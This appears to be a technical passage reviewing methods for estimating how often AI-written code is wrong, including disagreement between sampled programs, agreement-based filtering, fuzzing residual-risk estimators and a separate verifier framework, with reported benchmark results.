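Suppose a model includes the check for negative totals in 70% of its delivery functions, and one test order in ten has a negative total. Two functions give different results for a negative order with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Incoherence is then 4.2%, so the error is at least half that, or 2.1%. The true error is 3%. If the model always leaves out the check, all its functions give the same results, and the lower bound is zero although the true error is 10%.

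The same inequality holds when p is the probability that a program is wrong on at least one input. In the example, 42% of pairs differ somewhere, so p is at least 21%, compared with a true value of 30%. A team could get a lower bound on the error that remains after testing by comparing only programs that passed their tests, as long as each came from a separate attempt.

Valentin and colleagues tried the method with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. They measured the true error by comparing outputs with the benchmarks' reference solutions. The lower bound in the table is half the measured incoherence. Among tasks with some error, "Errors revealed" is the share on which the programs disagreed.

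| Model and benchmark | True error | Lower bound | Errors revealed | True error where all ten agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, HumanEval | 6.3% | 0.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 9.3% | 2.4% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 21.4% | 9.8% | 92% | 2.6% |
| Average of 16 models, HumanEval | 10.5% | 2.8% | 66% | 4.7% |
| Average of 16 models, MBPP | 30.1% | 6.0% | 69% | 18.7% |

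The bound was about a quarter of the true error on HumanEval and a fifth on MBPP. For Claude 4 Opus it was about a twentieth, and tasks on which all ten programs agreed had almost the same error rate as tasks in general. Llama's mistakes varied much more than Claude's, so its programs seldom agreed on a wrong answer. But strong models are not always as consistent in their mistakes as Claude. DeepSeek R1 had an error of 7.2% on HumanEval, and disagreement among its programs revealed 75% of the tasks with errors.

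Generating more programs, or more varied ones, reveals more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, and fifty revealed 81%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share from 54% to 81%. But more programs will not reveal a mistake that they all share. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description, or faults in the reference solution.

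Incoherence is much better at ranking models. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks with any disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share with any error, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 on the two benchmarks. A team could therefore use incoherence to choose a model without writing reference solutions, just as it could use mutation scores to choose a model for writing tests.

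Coverage is more useful for comparing programs than for testing a single one. If one delivery function lacks the check for negative totals and another has it, a coverage report on the second will show that the inputs never trigger the check. The tester can then try a negative total, on which the two functions will differ.

### Agreement as evidence that a program is right

Disagreement between programs gives only a lower bound on how many errors a model makes, so a low value doesn't show that the model makes few. Other researchers treat agreement as evidence of correctness, because they expect correct programs to all behave alike and wrong ones to fail in different ways.

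*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) grouped 100 programs per task by their outputs and returned one from the largest group only if that group was big enough. On LiveCodeBench, about 65% of programs were wrong without this filter. With it, the system answered 37% of the tasks, and at most 2% of those answers were wrong. A stricter threshold produced no wrong answers, but the system answered only 33 of the 212 tasks. Zero errors in 33 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 9%, and the rate on new tasks could be higher because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds using the same tasks.

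Four wrong answers on HumanEval had enough agreement to be accepted. All four came from misreading the task, and adding one clarifying sentence to each description led the model to a correct solution.

A simple vote can also fail when different mistakes give the same output. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coupon that requires at least 3 items and a subtotal of at least 25. Of seven programs, three are correct, two require a subtotal above 25, and two require more than 3 items. For an order of exactly 3 items with a subtotal of exactly 25, the four wrong programs all reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones.

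ExeCRE tries to avoid this by estimating how reliable each program is across many inputs. For each input, it records which programs gave the most common output. It then applies the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining the judgments of people whose error rates are unknown. In the coupon example, other inputs expose the two mistakes separately, so the method can give the three correct programs higher scores.

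Dong and colleagues accepted a program if its reliability score was at least 0.95. On 182 LiveCodeBench problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct, ignoring speed, was 88% for GPT-5.2, 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 69% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 50% for Llama 3.1 8B. The score estimates how consistently a program behaves across inputs and was not meant to be the probability that the whole program is correct. A team that read it that way would expect at most 5% of accepted programs to be wrong, but 12% to 50% were, depending on the model. Like passing tests, a high score is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model that wrote it is wrong more often.

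Dong and colleagues also checked whether shared mistakes mislead the method. When all the wrong programs for a problem behaved identically, the method accepted a wrong one in 10% of cases, compared with about 9% when they behaved differently. This small difference is only weak evidence that shared mistakes don't mislead the method, because every problem in the comparison had at least one correct program, which excludes cases where all ten share a mistake. Also, when the wrong programs behaved identically, they made up only about two of the ten on average, so the correct ones could easily outnumber them.

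In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) run 100 programs on up to 20 inputs and summarise their agreement as an entropy, a measure of how widely the programs' behaviour is spread. The entropy is 0 if all the programs behave alike, 1 if no two ever agree, and about 0.15 if the programs split into two equal groups that never agree with each other.

For GPT-4.1 mini on HumanEval, the correlation between this entropy and correctness was −0.987, so ranking tasks by entropy almost perfectly matched ranking them by correctness. For Mistral 7B on QuixBugs, a small set of programs to repair, the correlation was −0.495. One task asks for the even digits between two numbers, but DeepSeek-Coder's programs consistently returned even numbers, including 10 and 12. The entropy of these programs was only 0.05, yet none of them was correct.

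ExeCRE makes a yes-or-no decision about each program and Code-MUE ranks tasks by risk, but neither gives an error rate by itself. Ren and colleagues treat converting such a score into a probability as a separate problem, called calibration, which requires programs already known to be right or wrong. A team that has checked a random sample for this purpose can estimate the overall error rate from that sample alone. It can then use the agreement score to help decide which of the other programs to review first.

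### How often new inputs show new behaviour

Fuzzing tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. If a fuzzer runs for a week without finding a fault, its users want to know how likely the next input is to reveal one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in a survey, and each behaviour of the program, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species.

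The method estimates the chance that the next input will show new behaviour as

behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs run

This is because an input's behaviour would have been new to the rest of the run only if no other input showed it. The share of inputs for which this is true therefore approximates the chance that one more input will show something new. If 50 paths each occurred exactly once in a million inputs, that chance is about 0.005%.

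The first failure would be new behaviour, so the chance that the next input fails can't be higher than the chance that it shows new behaviour. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate even when every test has passed, which error seeding could not do. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certification companies could set limits on such an estimate when they assess software security.

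The limit holds only if the tester's definition of new behaviour separates failures from ordinary results. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) counts an input as a discovery if it covers new code. In the delivery function, a non-member's order of −10 runs the same lines as an order of 10, so the estimate based on new lines would soon fall to zero while the fault remained. Böhme likewise restricts the guarantee to faults that the testing tool can detect.

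The estimate can also be too high. One input that enters a new function may cover dozens of new lines, and simple estimators treat those lines as if each were discovered independently. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* therefore accounts for the links between parts of the program. Even a perfect estimate would give only a failure rate for the fuzzer's own inputs.

A more serious problem is that many fuzzers choose their inputs adaptively, keeping those that reached new code and making small changes to them. Suppose a fault appears only after a program has accepted a three-letter password, which it checks one letter at a time. Three random letters are right once in 17,576 attempts. Once the fuzzer has found the first two letters and changes only the third, it succeeds once in 26. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, use the term adaptive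 bias for this problem. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the run continues, so earlier inputs are a poor guide to later ones.

The evidence on how much this bias matters is mixed. In a first experiment, Böhme ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), the 2021 work showed that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk and that its new estimators were more realistic. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues say the same bias prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach.

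A model that receives a list of unexecuted lines or surviving mutants also chooses its next tests adaptively, so counting the behaviours that appeared exactly once in its tests would not give a sound estimate. The team could use those tests to find faults, then run a separate batch of independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate.

The method could also improve the mutation score, since Böhme counts killed mutants among the possible "species". Suppose random tests kill 900 of 1,000 mutants, including 20 each killed by exactly one test and 10 each killed by exactly two. Ecologists commonly estimate the number of undiscovered species by squaring the first count and dividing by twice the second, which here gives 20² ÷ (2 × 10), or 20. About 920 mutants can then be killed, so the score is 900 ÷ 920, or about 98%, instead of 90%. The other 80 are probably equivalent mutants or beyond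 the reach of this kind of test. The corrected score still doesn't show whether real errors are as easy to catch as mutants.

### Separating the checker from the builder

Sion and April propose changing who produces the evidence. If one agent writes both the program and its tests, a misreading of the specification can affect both. Even an agent that understands the specification may test only the cases it thought of. In their framework, the builder's own tests are never sufficient evidence for release.

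A separate verifier, which does not see the builder's conversation or tests, works in two phases. First, without seeing the code, it writes tests from the specification and the function names, and these tests are frozen. It then reads the code, looks for surviving mutants and adds more tests. The builder receives an example of each failure but not the test, so it can't easily fit the program to the tests. A person approves the list of what the verifier must demonstrate and makes the final decision.

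Sion and April tried the two testing phases on three small Python services, one of which handled documents and payments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so they measured the tests on 46 faults planted in the reference versions and chosen to pass a small set of visible tests. The table's mutation scores are medians over the three services, and its last column gives averages.

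| Tests written by | Mutation score | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| Separate verifier, specification only | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Separate verifier, specification and code | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Separate verifier, both phases in turn | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 as verifier, both phases in turn | 96.6% | 85.1% |

The two-phase verifier detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. The two did not differ on the other 34. On the document service, the builder correctly tied a payment's retry key to the user, but never tested this. The builder's tests all still passed with a planted fault that tied the key to the login session instead.

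Mutation score would have been a poor substitute for d here. With p at 0.3, the builder's score of 95.2% implies that 2% of passing programs are wrong, while its detection rate for planted faults implies 6%. GPT-5.5's tests also had a slightly higher mutation score than those Claude wrote from the specification and code together, but detected fewer faults.

Mutants still helped find gaps. When Claude worked in two phases, it wrote tests first from the specification and then from the code and its surviving mutants. Both sets of tests detected 186 combinations of fault and run. The first set alone detected another 27, and the second alone detected another 7.

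Using a model from another company did not help, but the study compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task. Using different authors also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Sion and April cite, programs that people had developed independently failed in correlated ways.

The specification-only phase offers some protection against shared misreadings, because the verifier also lists what the specification leaves open. It raised at least one question in 91% of runs. If the shop's rule said nothing about negative totals, a question about them would be more useful than ten programs that all charged 5. But the verifier missed some questions, such as whether an administrator may read every document, which it did not ask in any configuration.

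Separate tests can also reject correct programs. After correcting a fault in their own test runner, Sion and April found that the two-phase verifier's tests still rejected 8 of the 15 correct programs, although fewer than 1% of its tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to reject a correct program, and if 1% of tests are wrong, about 39% of suites with 50 tests contain at least one wrong test.

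The framework reports which requirements the verifier has and hasn't confirmed. It gives no overall score because no research shows how to combine such different kinds of evidence. The study can't supply an error rate either. Even if the 15 correct programs had been a random sample of independent tasks, they would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 18%.
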